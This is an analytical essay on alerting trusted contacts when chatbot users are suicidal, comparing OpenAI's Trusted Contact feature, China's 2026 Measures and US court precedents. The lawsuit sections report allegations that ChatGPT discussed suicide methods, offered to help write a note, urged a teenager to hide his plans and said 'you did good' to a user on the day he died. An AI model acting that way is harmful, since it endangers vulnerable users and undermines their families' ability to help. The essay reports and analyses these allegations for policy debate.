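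The comparison with Ulysses also fails because he was tied up only for a short stretch of sea, and his crew could see when they had passed the island. A contact named in March might still be on file three years later, after the friendship has ended. Unlike Ulysses, the woman can also leave. If ChatGPT won't let her remove her sister as a contact, she can close the app or open another chatbot, and next time she may not mention what she is planning. Some people would never sign up for something they couldn't cancel.

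OpenAI's design follows the user's present choice. A user can remove a contact by selecting "Remove" and confirming, and OpenAI mentions no waiting period. The warning comes before the human review, so the woman has some time to act on it, perhaps most of an hour. OpenAI doesn't say whether removing her sister would stop a review already under way.

If the woman removes her sister as her trusted contact, the sister gets a short notice. At one in the morning, that might worry her enough to call, or it might seem like a snub, since it gives no reason. Correcting a phone number requires the same removal and then a new invitation, so the woman has no protection until her sister accepts again. If she types "please don't tell my sister" but leaves the settings alone, OpenAI describes nothing that would treat this as a withdrawal. Reviewers would presumably see the plea and could still send the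 alert. A user who is too distressed to find the right menu therefore has less control than a calmer one.

Immediate removal is a sensible default for a company that can't examine anyone. But OpenAI could also let the woman decide in March, as Washington does. She could choose whether a removal takes effect at once or after a day, and she could name a second person to switch to immediately if her sister became the wrong contact. The current one-contact limit rules out naming a second person. A delay might cause legal problems in Europe, where people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. Where a delay is lawful, the option would give people like those in Whiteside's groups a promise that holds on a bad night, without imposing a delay on anyone else.

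### What the contact takes on

If the reviewers decide to send the alert, the woman's sister receives a few sentences by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. In OpenAI's published sample, the contact reads that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It includes a request to reach out, a link to advice, and a caution that the system may have misread the conversation. A reviewer at OpenAI knows what the woman wrote, whether there is a plan, and whether the danger is tonight or next month, but can't tell her sister.

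The woman's sister has agreed to the role, which is an important protection, but nobody has trained her for it. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* offers sound but limited advice. It encourages her to ask plainly about suicide, because research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts, and to ask whether the woman is thinking of doing something today or soon. It warns against making the woman feel guilty, for example by telling her how much her death would hurt everyone. It also suggests opening by saying that the woman hasn't seemed like herself lately, but this could sound insincere because ChatGPT has already warned the woman that it might contact her sister.

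The sister's position is hardest if the woman doesn't pick up. Under the guide, she should try another way of reaching her, consider asking someone else to check, and call the emergency services if she believes the danger is immediate. So she may have to decide whether to involve the police, a decision OpenAI has preferred not to make. In some ways she is better placed to make it, because she probably knows the address, who else has a key and how the woman would react to officers at the door. But she has to decide without seeing the conversation, which is the most important evidence. OpenAI could help by letting users agree in advance that the alert may include one further fact, such as whether they mentioned a plan for that day. Some users would surely prefer that to sharing either nothing or a full transcript.

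OpenAI tells contacts several times that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. The sister may find that hard to believe if she sleeps through the alert and learns in the morning that the woman has died. An alert can arrive at any hour, and OpenAI gives the sister no way to say when she is reachable. It reminds the woman that her contact may not always be available and that the feature is not an emergency service.

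Ending the arrangement is also harder for the contact than for the user. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, someone who has already accepted must write to the company's support staff, and the removal can take up to a week. The sister could therefore receive an alert several days after asking to stop. The user learns only that her contact is unavailable, so the sister doesn't have to explain, but this could leave a vulnerable person guessing at the reason. OpenAI suggests that the contact tell the user directly if comfortable doing so.

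### What other companies offer adults

OpenAI appears to be the only large chatbot company that lets adults choose someone for it to alert. Anthropic trains Claude to encourage distressed users to turn to people they trust, and it supplies the banner and the safety plan, but the user still has to make contact. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) commits its chatbot Pi to acknowledging users' distress, encouraging them to seek support and directing them to local crisis services.

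Google has made referral easier without adding a contact. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced that when Gemini recognizes a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it will show a "one-touch" panel for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline. The option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, which suggests that Gemini no longer ends the exchange at that point, as it did in February 2026.

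Meta, by contrast, announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), which mostly concerns teenagers, that it was building a way to contact emergency services when anyone, adult or teen, seems at imminent risk of suicide in a conversation with Meta AI. This could help users who have named nobody and would never call a helpline. But the announcement doesn't mention asking adults beforehand, so a woman who would want her sister to come might get the police instead.

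## The case for requiring companies to contact someone

Trusted Contact protects only the people who turn it on, and someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts from her family has good reason to leave it off. Supporters of a legal requirement would therefore make providers collect a contact from every user and alert the contact when the user's life is in danger, even if the user objects.

Supporters argue that a requirement would enrol people who wouldn't sign up by choice. Having to ask a relative to be on call may put off people like the woman in the invented conversation. If everybody had to fill in a form, she could enter her sister's number on an ordinary day, as she would for a gym or a new employer, without admitting to a problem. The requirement would take away her choice, but it would also remove much of the embarrassment that keeps people in danger from signing up.

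Supporters also think a company that knows about a danger has to act on it. Most people would expect a passer-by who heard a stranger say which day she planned to die to tell someone. A chatbot company is better placed to act, because it builds software to find such messages. If the Florida complaint is accurate, OpenAI's servers held perhaps the clearest warning anyone had of that man's death. Zhang Jiyu, a law and technology scholar at Renmin University, takes this view in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Zhang would have the chatbot respond supportively to general risks and alert designated contacts in more serious cases.

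If alerts are voluntary, a company can attract distressed users by promising never to tell anyone, and a more careful rival may lose them. A rule that binds every company removes that advantage. Chen Liang, dean of a school of AI and law in Chongqing, says in Chen (2026), *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, that legislation will force providers to stop chasing immersion and "user stickiness". He was talking about emotional dependence, but the same reasoning applies to alerts, as long as users can't move to a service that ignores the rule.

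Xin Yanyan, a governance researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces the disagreement to different ideas of the user. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California, Xin writes that the American approach leaves people to decide how close they get to a chatbot and to live with the result, with legal intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and ties to other people. On that view, telling a sister who is already part of the user's life is one way of protecting the user. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin said that providers will inevitably have to intervene, but that they still have to work out in practice how to balance protection against users' autonomy.

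### What China's Measures require

China has turned this view into law. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, which govern human-like AI services and took effect on July 15.

China had long restricted children's gaming and internet use, and its regulators now applied similar methods to chatbots. Chinese policy discussions often cited an American case in which a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son's death. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, found no equally well-known chatbot suicide in China.

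China's interim Measures, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, cover AI services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that keep up a continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such an interaction, so a work assistant might be covered if people confide in it every night. The Measures probably don't cover chatbots run from abroad. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, China's earlier rules on generative AI expressly apply to foreign providers, while the new Measures don't mention them.

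Under Article 12, providers must have users register and give necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy, and sets two levels of response.

When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must produce soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm or die by suicide, or is in another extreme situation that threatens life or health, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, see this as a change in approach by regulators, who no longer treat human-like AI as a tool that passively produces content and now expect providers to recognize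 and respond to risk at some minimum level.

Suppose the woman used a Chinese companion app. When she said she hoped not to wake up, the app would probably have to reply kindly and suggest that she get help. When she named a day, the company would have to contact her sister. Unlike OpenAI under Trusted Contact, it wouldn't have to warn her first or have anyone read the conversation, and the only deadline is "promptly". The Measures also don't specify what the message should contain. Article 16 restricts sharing users' conversations with third parties without their consent, so a cautious company would send a short notice without a transcript. Oddly, the Measures don't expressly require the app to provide a helpline number, which even the mildest American laws require.

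Article 13 also requires companies to contact someone over a major financial loss. That makes sense when a swindler is talking an elderly man out of his savings. But the article applies to adults of any age, and read literally, it would require a company to contact a man's wife because he told its chatbot that he had lost a lot of money on a stock market bet. He may be in no physical danger and may want to tell her himself.

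Regulators can check a provider's arrangements before anyone is harmed. A provider must file a safety assessment when it launches a human-like service, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that an app's assessment and filings are complete.

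China's fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and harm results, the fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. California's SB 243 sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, so thirty violations would cost a company as much as China's largest fine. A large company has more to fear from the Chinese regulators' power to stop new registrations or shut down the service.

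### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on December 27, 2025, and took comments until January 25, according to its notice, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* has a translation of that version. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
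|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | The same, if the emotional interaction is continuous |
| Who must register a contact | Minors and elderly people | Users in general |
| A user states an intention to die by suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
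| Danger to property | The provider notifies an elderly user's contact | The provider contacts any user's guardian or emergency contact after or during a major loss |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft's most intrusive requirement was that a person take over the chatbot's conversation with a user in crisis. Singer and Sheehan call the idea "striking and logistically complicated" and report the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a person suddenly joining a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. A provider would also have needed enough trained staff to step in at any hour.

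The regulator doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it dropped the takeover. One of its officials described the final Measures' aims only in general terms, as sound development, security and the protection of people's rights. Geopolitechs sees the change as pragmatic, since the final text also relaxed several other rigid requirements. That is plausible, and Daum's objection may have played a part.

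But the regulator removed more than it needed to. Daum's objection to a stranger joining the conversation has much less force against a reviewer who reads the exchange and decides whether to call the woman's sister. The final Measures require providers to have suitable staff for managing content, but those staff don't have to look at a case before an alert goes out, so a fully automatic alert could satisfy Article 13.

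The draft would have made providers contact someone about any user who spoke of suicide, but it required only minors and elderly people to supply a contact at registration, so a company might have had nobody to call about a 30-year-old. The final text fixed this gap by extending the request for a contact to users in general, though a provider might be able to argue from the phrase "necessary information such as" that it doesn't need one for a healthy adult.

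### When an intention is clear enough

Translations of Article 13 differ on when the provider is to act. In the English version, the provider acts when the user "clearly expresses an intention" to self-harm or die by suicide. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, has the provider act when an extreme, life-threatening state is clearly apparent.

The difference between the English and Japanese versions could decide whether anyone calls. Suppose the woman never mentions a plan, but writes that she has found a new home for her cat, paid her rent to the end of the month and left a letter for her sister. She has expressed no intention under the English version, but her state may well be clear under the Japanese one. Even her earlier message, where she said she had been thinking of killing herself and asked about methods, is borderline under both. Fiction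 causes the opposite problem, because explicit words may be a character's and not the user's.

It is also uncertain how much discretion a provider has once the danger is clear. Han Kun's lawyers write that the provider must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary", but neither translation includes that qualification. It would let a reviewer decide not to alert a husband who is listed as the emergency contact but whom the user has described as violent. Without it, the company would have to contact him.

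Technical standards could settle some of this, since China often issues a broad regulation and leaves the details to a standards committee. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the responsible committee, for deciding when a conversation counts as emotional. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the AI recognizes the user's emotions, those emotions affect its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. An assistant that notices despair and answers more gently would meet the first two. A company could stay outside the rules by making its product less attentive to emotions, because an assistant that notices nothing might meet none of the conditions.

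Two weeks after the Measures took effect, the country still lacked the supporting standards. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) that the authorities needed to develop them further. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), want regulators to define the core concepts and to consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. The second change might help a provider notice a severely depressed adult who is neither young nor old, but it would also give the provider a reason to collect some of her most sensitive information.

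### Contacts who don't exist or don't know

Requiring users to register a contact gives the company a phone number, but the number may be useless. The Measures don't require a provider to confirm that the contact exists, knows the user or has agreed to the role. The woman could enter a wrong digit, the number of her own second phone or a former colleague's number. Real-name registration helps a company check who its user is, but not whether she has given a genuine contact. Minors can get round even the identity check by registering with an adult's ID or phone number, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

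The people most determined to keep their thoughts secret have the strongest reason to make up a contact, which weakens the argument about enrolment but doesn't defeat it. Many people will register when they aren't thinking about suicide and give a real number because that is easiest, and some of them will be in danger a year later.

A provider could test the number by sending the contact a message and waiting for an answer, as OpenAI does. That would catch most made-up numbers, but it would also tell the woman's sister that she uses a companion chatbot, which she may have wanted to keep private. Some users also have nobody to name, and lonely people are among those most drawn to companion chatbots. A service that requires a willing contact would turn some of them away. If it accepts any number instead, it would have no real contact to alert when they are in crisis.

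OpenAI's invitation also prepares the contact for an alert. Under the Chinese rule, the sister might first learn of the arrangement from a late-night message sent by a company she has never heard of, and she could reasonably take it for a scam.

### Pressure to send too many alerts

A provider that alerts no one before a user's suicide risks the highest fine, an order to close and public anger. The Measures set no comparable penalty for alarming a family because a user wrote a short story about suicide, although a careless alert could still violate the company's duty to protect privacy. The company's safest course may therefore be to send an automatic alert whenever a user writes explicitly about suicide.

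Too many alerts would also harm people who are in danger. After several false alarms, the woman's sister may stop treating the messages as urgent, and the woman may have switched to another chatbot. The low fines somewhat reduce the pressure on companies to send too many alerts, but the threat of closure does not. A better rule would require companies to have a trained person review each case and to warn the user if there is time, and it would protect a company that reasonably decides not to send an alert. The Chinese Measures do none of this. Supporters of compulsion could accept all three changes without giving up their main claim that a user's earlier failure to enrol shouldn't decide whether anyone hears of the danger.

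### Companies that close the service instead

A company can avoid the problem by withdrawing the product. On July 4, ByteDance and Alibaba told users that Doubao and Qwen would end their features for building and chatting with custom AI characters on July 15, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Tencent had closed a similar feature in Yuanbao on June 30, according to Just Security. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used the characters.

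Existing characters also stopped working. Users could still read and save their old conversations, but TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reported that the data would be unrecoverable after October 15. On the social platform Rednote, some people mourned characters they had modeled on dead relatives or partners. Some parents were relieved because they had worried about how much their small children used such companions. Losing a daily companion at short notice may distress a lonely person, and the Measures require only that the company announce the closure.

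The closures are evidence about the burden of the Measures as a whole, but they don't show how much Article 13's duty to contact someone added to it. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reported that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules and that neither answered Caixin's questions about the decision. The Measures also forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence, ban virtual partners for minors and limit the use of sensitive conversations for training. Any of these rules could have made the characters not worth keeping.

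Still, it is awkward for supporters of compulsory alerts that the companies removed the characters but kept their general assistants. ByteDance directed users who wanted characters to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where Article 13 plainly applies. But someone who stays with Doubao and tells the ordinary assistant about her despair may be using a service outside the Measures. If so, the rule has moved her from a product whose provider had to contact someone to one whose provider has no such duty.

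Just Security reports that smaller companion apps kept running. Users who moved to them are still covered if those apps comply with the Measures, but otherwise the law has given an advantage to the companies that do least, which it should prevent. There seem to be no public reports of a penalty under the Measures so far, which could mean that providers comply or that regulators are waiting to enforce them until the standards are ready. It is also unclear how many contacts the companies have alerted, so outsiders can't yet judge how Article 13 works in practice.

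### Proposals for adults outside China

California, New York, Oregon and Washington rely on referral for adults. Even on its strictest reading, California's stalled AB 1988 would have left each company to write its own policy on notifying contacts or authorities. Meta's plan to contact emergency services about adults is voluntary. It is unclear whether lawmakers in any other country have proposed requiring companies to alert someone about adult users.

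In Singer and Sheehan's view, China and California differ in method. China prescribes what a provider must do and has a regulator supervise it. California relies largely on disclosure and private lawsuits to address self-harm, and leaves companies more freedom to choose their safeguards. Before anyone has died, a Chinese official can ask a provider how it would reach a user's contact. In California, a bereaved family has to persuade a court after the death that the company should have done more.

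## The case for a duty of care enforced by the courts

A bereaved family can go to court even where no statute mentions chatbots. Supporters of this fourth position think courts should settle what providers owe. In their view, a provider that knows a user is in danger must respond reasonably, and what is reasonable depends on the facts. In the invented conversation, it might mean alerting the woman's sister. If she had named her husband as her contact and later described him as violent, it might mean not alerting him and working harder to connect her with a counselor. It is easier for a jury to account for such a detail than to provide for it in a fixed rule like China's Article 13.

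Lawsuits also bring out facts. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, so a family can learn when the software flagged a conversation, whether anyone read it and which safeguards staff proposed. By contrast, California's public health department will get only a yearly count of notices and a description of the protocol.

To win a negligence suit, the family must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the death. Duty is the hardest of these to establish when the complaint is that the company alerted nobody.

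### Why the law lets strangers walk past

The common law, the judge-made rules that American states inherited from England, does not require a passer-by to tell anyone when a stranger says which day she plans to die. Under the same rule, a good swimmer who watches a stranger drown without helping is not liable to the stranger's family.

There are three main exceptions. A hospital must look after its patients and a school its pupils, because the law recognizes a special relationship between them. Someone who has put another person in danger must take reasonable steps to limit the harm. And someone who has begun to help must do so with care, at least if carelessness would leave the person worse off or if others have relied on the help. A family suing a chatbot company could argue that the company had a special relationship with people who confided in its chatbot every night, that the chatbot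 made the danger worse, or that the company promised an alert and never sent it.

California courts also weigh policy factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how much blame the defendant deserves, and the burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community. These factors leave judges some discretion, and the state's highest court has written that "legal duties are not discoverable facts of nature".

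### What therapists and pastors owe

That remark comes from the best-known case on warnings. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

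In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning the person or calling the police. The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they may save. Plaintiffs will probably cite that reply against a chatbot company that argues its software is too unreliable.

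Yet the campus police also knew of the threat and had Poddar in custody. The court found that this knowledge and opportunity to act were not enough to establish a duty, because the parents had described no special relationship between the officers and Poddar.

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal declined to extend the *Tarasoff* decision to suicide. Tammy Bellah had died of an overdose in April 1973 while her parents were away. Her psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide, and her parents argued that he should have warned them. The court read *Tarasoff* as allowing a therapist to break a confidence only when other people were in danger, and it feared that a duty to report suicidal tendencies would interfere with treatment.

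The court still said that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take suitable preventive measures. If the Bellahs had not sued too late, it would have sent the case to trial to determine what those measures were. *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), a later Court of Appeal decision, rejected the argument that a psychiatrist owes no such care to a patient he treats outside a hospital. In California, a psychiatrist can therefore owe a suicidal patient substantial care without having to phone her family.

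Unlicensed counselors owe less than licensed ones. Kenneth Nally, who was 24, took an overdose in March 1979 and told two pastors who visited him in the hospital that he was sorry he had survived. The pastors didn't pass this on. Less than three weeks later he killed himself, and his parents sued the church. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected any general duty on unlicensed counselors to refer suicidal people to professionals. It held that foreseeing the harm or knowing of the danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it.

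*Nally* is OpenAI's most useful precedent, because trial judges in California have to follow it. Some of its reasons apply well to a chatbot company. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and the court worried that people in need would avoid counseling if they thought what they said could get them committed. Other reasons apply poorly, because the court wanted to protect voluntary, noncommercial help and was reluctant to judge religious teaching, while OpenAI runs a business. Nally's parents also knew he was suicidal. They had turned down a psychiatrist's offer to arrange his commitment, and five physicians and a psychiatrist saw him in his last weeks. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know she was suicidal. Two of the seven justices would have recognized a duty even in Nally's case, but thought the pastors had met it.

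### What schools and universities owe

Courts in other states have been more willing to find a duty. In *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County* (1991), Maryland's highest court considered the death of Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old who had told friends she meant to kill herself. Her friends told a school counselor. When counselors questioned Nicole, she denied it, and they didn't tell her father. She died soon afterwards in a murder-suicide with another girl. The court held that school counselors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they have notice that a pupil intends it. Since a call to her father would have taken little effort and the possible harm was a child's death, even a fairly remote risk could justify the duty.

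*Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) concerned Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student who died by suicide on campus in 2009. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a university has a duty to act if it actually knows that a student has stated plans or an intention to kill himself, or has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before. Knowing only that he has suicidal thoughts does not create the duty, and staff who aren't clinicians don't have to look for hidden intentions.

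A university satisfies the duty by starting its suicide prevention protocol, if it has one. If it has none, staff should contact officials who can help the student get clinical care and, if he refuses it, notify his emergency contact. In an emergency, they should call the police or an ambulance. MIT still won because Nguyen had told no one there of a plan to kill himself, and his earlier suicide attempts came more than a year before he enrolled.

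### Which of them a chatbot company resembles

The table sets the cases beside a chatbot company.

| Defendant | Relationship with the person in danger | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital, California | Has custody of the patient | Reasonable precautions against suicide |
| Psychiatrist with an outpatient, California | Treats her under a professional license | Reasonable care, but no warning to her parents |
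| Pastors, California | Counsel church members free of charge | No duty to refer or warn |
| School counselors, Maryland | Look after a child in the parents' place | Reasonable steps, which may include telling a parent |
| University, Massachusetts | Enrolls the student and may house him | Its own protocol, or help in getting care and then a call to the emergency contact |
| Chatbot company | Supplies software to people it never meets | Undecided |

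Plaintiffs often compare chatbots with therapists, since many people use them that way. The comparison would help a family that complains of dangerous replies, but it does little for a family that says the company should have called them, because under *Bellah* even a therapist wouldn't have had to call. Schools are a better comparison for a family whose child has died, though a school, unlike a chatbot company, has the child in its care for much of the day and knows whom to call.

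The Massachusetts university seems the best model for adults. It doesn't treat or control the student, and its duty begins only when he has disclosed something definite. If a court applied that standard to the woman in the invented conversation, her wish not to wake up would not trigger the duty, but naming a day would. The company would then follow its protocol or, if it had none, try to get her to accept help before alerting her sister. However, a court could reasonably doubt that a chatbot account creates the same bond as enrollment. A university may have ten thousand students, all of whom have applied and enrolled, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users, some of whom have given OpenAI little more than an email address.

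It is also unclear when a company "knows" about a danger. In the cases above, a person had heard the warning. If software flags a message and no one reads it, OpenAI has a record of the danger, but perhaps no knowledge in the sense that the Massachusetts court meant. A company could protect itself by employing fewer reviewers if courts counted only the messages that a person had read. But if they counted every flag, the company might owe something to more than a million people a week. The *Tarasoff* test covers what a therapist should have determined, so a similar test could make the company responsible for the flags that a reasonably staffed review team would have read. That is probably the fairest answer, though a jury would have to decide how large the team should have been.

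### Adam Raine's case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their son Adam died that April at 16. PPC Land counted seven causes of action, most of which concern what ChatGPT did. The parents allege that it discussed suicide methods with Adam, offered to help write a suicide note and drew him away from his family. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that it had become a "suicide coach".

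The complaint also contains the most detailed allegation so far about what a company's systems had detected. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say nobody stepped in or told them. They also allege that when Adam wrote of leaving a sign of his plans where his family would find it, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. They want the court to order OpenAI to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.

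The confidence figures are the software's estimate of how likely a message was to concern self-harm, not how likely its author was to attempt suicide. But the number of flags over several months is hard to dismiss, and a reviewer who saw only the top 23 messages would probably have been alarmed.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from evading its safeguards. This defense relies on the view that referral is enough. A jury might accept that view. It might also conclude that ChatGPT had detected the danger each time it recommended help, and ask why its response had not changed.

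### The other suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raines' case with eleven others in one proceeding, JCCP 5431, so that a single judge can manage the evidence and motions (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, while Matthew Raine opposed it. Each family keeps its own claim. The order also paused all twelve cases, including any further challenge to whether the complaints state a valid claim, until that judge was appointed.

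The number of cases has grown quickly. There were about two dozen in July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*), and 33 by December 1 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The public rulings so far are about how to organize the litigation. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. There seems to be no trial date yet and no decision on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty. Lawyers expect the litigation to last for years.

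Most of the claims are about harm that the product allegedly did. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that ChatGPT was designed to foster dependence by remembering intimate details and tending to agree with the user, and that OpenAI didn't warn customers of the risk. Here "failure to warn" means that the company put no adequate warning on its product, not that it failed to call a relative. Zane Shamblin's parents also allege that the product did harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, quotes the message ChatGPT allegedly sent on the morning he died, when he indicated that it was time. It said goodbye and told him "you did good". If that is accurate, his family doesn't need to rely on a duty to rescue, because they can argue that the company's product contributed to the danger.

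Several plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI should have alerted someone. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after asking ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. His father alleges that the chatbot romanticized death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, accuses OpenAI of not alerting the family, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit after ChatGPT allegedly discouraged hotline contact*. In a statement in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, she compared safeguards such as stopping certain conversations to seat belts, which early cars lacked.

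Paul Hebert's claim is unusual because he survived and because he says the company was notified outside the chat. In a suit filed in May 2026, he alleges that OpenAI failed to answer four notifications about suicide sent to it in 2025. Tech Observer reports that the 54-page complaint accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and intentional infliction of emotional distress. OpenAI had not commented publicly. If Hebert can prove that the notifications arrived, he avoids much of the argument about whether a software flag counts as knowledge, but he would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to answer him.

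Lawyers can join the two kinds of claim by treating the missing alert as a product defect. A maker of power saws can't excuse a missing guard by saying it has no duty to rescue strangers, and a chatbot without a way to send alerts might be defective in the same way. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the strict liability rules for products and leave the families to prove negligence. Whether courts classify ChatGPT as a product or a service may therefore matter as much to the future of alerts as anything in the old suicide cases.

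After Sophie Rottenberg's death, her mother, Laura Reiley, asked in an op-ed whether chatbots should have to report talk of self-harm, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line to Sophie. In a case like hers, where the chatbot answers fairly well and the only complaint is that it alerted no one, current law gives the family very little to rely on.

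Causation is another obstacle, because the family has to persuade a jury that an alert would probably have prevented the death. They have to show that someone would have seen the alert, reached the person in time and been able to help. The Raines lived with their son, so they can make that argument more easily than a father whose adult daughter lived in another country.

State governments are also suing, on other grounds. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated complaints. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida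 had brought a similar case in June, which a federal judge returned to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). To win a deception claim, a state must prove that OpenAI's claims were misleading, but it doesn't have to prove that the company had a duty to rescue any user.

### Danger to other people

OpenAI has stated its position on warnings most directly in a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

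Courts have been more willing to require warnings when the danger is to someone else. Tatiana Tarasoff hadn't agreed to anything, and she couldn't protect herself because she didn't know she was in danger. A suicidal person already knows of the danger, and a warning would reveal what she herself said in confidence. Many judges also hesitate to override an adult's choice about whom to tell. OpenAI's policy on calling the police also distinguished danger to others from danger to oneself.

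A suicidal user sometimes has a stronger claim to a duty of care than a victim of violence. The user has perhaps talked to OpenAI's product for months, which is at least a start toward a special relationship, while a student shot by a stranger has never dealt with the company. A company also can't easily warn the victims of a mass shooting if the gunman never says whom he will attack. The duty is easier to apply when the victim is known. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked after his former girlfriend, who had identified both herself and him, said that she was in immediate danger.

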